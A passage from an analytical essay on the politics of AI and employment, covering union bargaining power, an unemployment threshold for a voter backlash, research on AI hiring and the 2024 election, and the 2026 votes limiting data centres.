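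These workers, who made the chips that AI runs on, weren't asking for protection from it, and the boom gave them more bargaining power. It weakens copywriters' bargaining power, because a strike is only a threat if the employer can't carry on without the strikers. The screenwriters and actors who struck in 2023 did so while studios still needed them to make films and programmes. If a copywriters' union waited to strike until clients were satisfied with AI text, the strike might have no effect.

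Most American office workers have no union, so they can ask a manager about AI individually but can't make the company negotiate or threaten to stop a whole department's work. Firms can also reduce office staff by not replacing people who leave, which gives the remaining workers no obvious moment to protest. Few workers have received even basic information, the AFL-CIO's survey on workplace monitoring found.

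Unions have nevertheless won some legal protections for workers who have never belonged to one. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the rules on layoff notices and automated dismissals, but these are much weaker than what a union with strong bargaining power can get from an employer. A studio's contract with actors, for instance, sets minimum pay for the use of a digital replica.

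### Two points of unemployment

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* counts public opposition to AI as a backlash only when voters demand concrete and punitive policies; a low opinion of AI isn't enough. By that high standard, the essay found no backlash in May 2026. AI wasn't among Americans' 20 most important issues, and when Fox News asked people to name the most important one in their own words, no more than 1% could have said AI. The essay predicts that a backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame.

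The figure comes from research on presidential elections, in which each extra point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote:

lost vote share ≈ 1 × rise in unemployment

A rise of two points would therefore mean losing two points of the vote, enough to have turned Trump's victory in 2024 into a defeat. The essay describes the threshold as arbitrary and speculative. It also notes that the research covers ordinary downturns, in which output falls too, whereas the AI companies predict that jobs will disappear while the economy booms.

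Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, so the threshold would be about 6%. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, that means about 3.4 million more people out of work. The job cuts from January to November that employers attributed to AI equal about 4% of that increase. The essay cites a survey of economists who expected unemployment of around 5% in general, and 6% in 2030 if AI advanced rapidly. On those forecasts, unemployment would reach the threshold only if AI advanced rapidly.

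However, voters could punish Republicans for high unemployment without demanding restrictions on AI, and could elect a Democrat with much the same AI policy. The formula gives a rough idea of when job losses would change who wins elections, but not of when they would lead people to want an automation tax.

The threshold could also be too high. The essay itself describes research showing that downturns change the votes of far more people than lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. Parents whose children can't find a first job may react while the national unemployment rate is still low. If job losses were concentrated in a few cities or professions, the politicians representing those workers might face their anger long before national unemployment reached 6%.

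The cause of job losses may be harder to establish than the losses themselves. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) warn that the full effect of AI on work might become apparent only in a recession. In past recessions, routine jobs fell sharply and didn't come back. In a new recession, some people would blame AI for the lost jobs and others would blame the recession, and layoff notices with the AI box left blank would do little to settle the disagreement.

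### AI hiring and the 2024 vote

Some evidence suggests that AI has already changed votes by creating jobs rather than eliminating them. Antoniades and colleagues compared US counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They measured the number of vacancies per unemployed person and how much of that was due to jobs involving AI. To separate the effect of AI from other local changes, they combined the sudden boom after ChatGPT's release with each county's occupations.

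The Democratic share of the vote rose by 3.4 points where AI jobs increased demand for workers by one standard deviation, an increase of only about 0.1% in the share of AI vacancies. The rise was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 in Democratic strongholds. The researchers' explanations are that moderate voters rewarded President Biden's party for a better local economy, and that the new jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

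That is a very large effect for so few jobs. Places that hire AI specialists may have been doing well for other reasons, although Antoniades and colleagues adjusted for robots, imports, Covid-19 and broader local conditions. Democrats also held the presidency in 2024, so it is hard to tell whether voters were moving left or rewarding the party in power. If they were mainly rewarding the party in power, a similar boom under Trump would have helped Republicans.

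The result supports the essay's assumption that AI can affect elections through employment. But the study measured hiring, so it can't show how people vote when AI destroys jobs.

### Whether the backlash has begun

In November 2026, voters passed dozens of limits on data centres while unemployment was 4%. A moratorium is a concrete demand that hurts the industry, so by the essay's definition at least one backlash has started without mass unemployment. The essay addresses this objection by citing the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that people oppose data centres mostly because they don't want large buildings near their homes, and care less about AI itself.

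Axios uses the word more loosely, counting audiences booing executives, workers threatening strikes and protesters delaying data centres. The head of the bank Standard Chartered had to apologise for saying that AI would replace "lower-value human capital". Investors told the bank Morgan Stanley that their main concerns about public anger were job losses and electricity bills, and SpaceX warned in its share prospectus that unrest over AI could lead to restrictions. These companies treated public anger as a business risk before unemployment had risen. OpenAI published new commitments to the communities around its data centres two days after the midterms.

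Job fear may have contributed to the votes on data centres even though the campaigns rarely mentioned it. A paralegal who is afraid of AI can't vote on whether her firm uses it, but she may get to vote on the data centre outside town. Cameron writes that employment fears are part of what drives opposition to AI. To test this for data centres, a pollster could ask voters in Ohio and Illinois how likely they thought they were to lose their job, and compare the answers of those who voted for and against the limits. If job fear mattered, voters who felt more at risk should have supported the limits more often than voters who felt safer but had similar incomes and electricity bills and lived about as far from the site.

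*Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports a pre-election survey of 5,062 adults, completed on 4 October, which found growing concern that people who want work can't find it. The AP-NORC poll had just found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But the measures that passed in 2026 limited buildings or required notices and human decisions, and none taxed automation or required firms in general to keep people in their jobs. Stephanie Aliaga, a J.P. Morgan strategist quoted by Cameron, says that even the efforts to slow data centres before the election had been temporary or had "struggled to advance". The 12 governors who supported bans or moratoriums have not yet delivered them.
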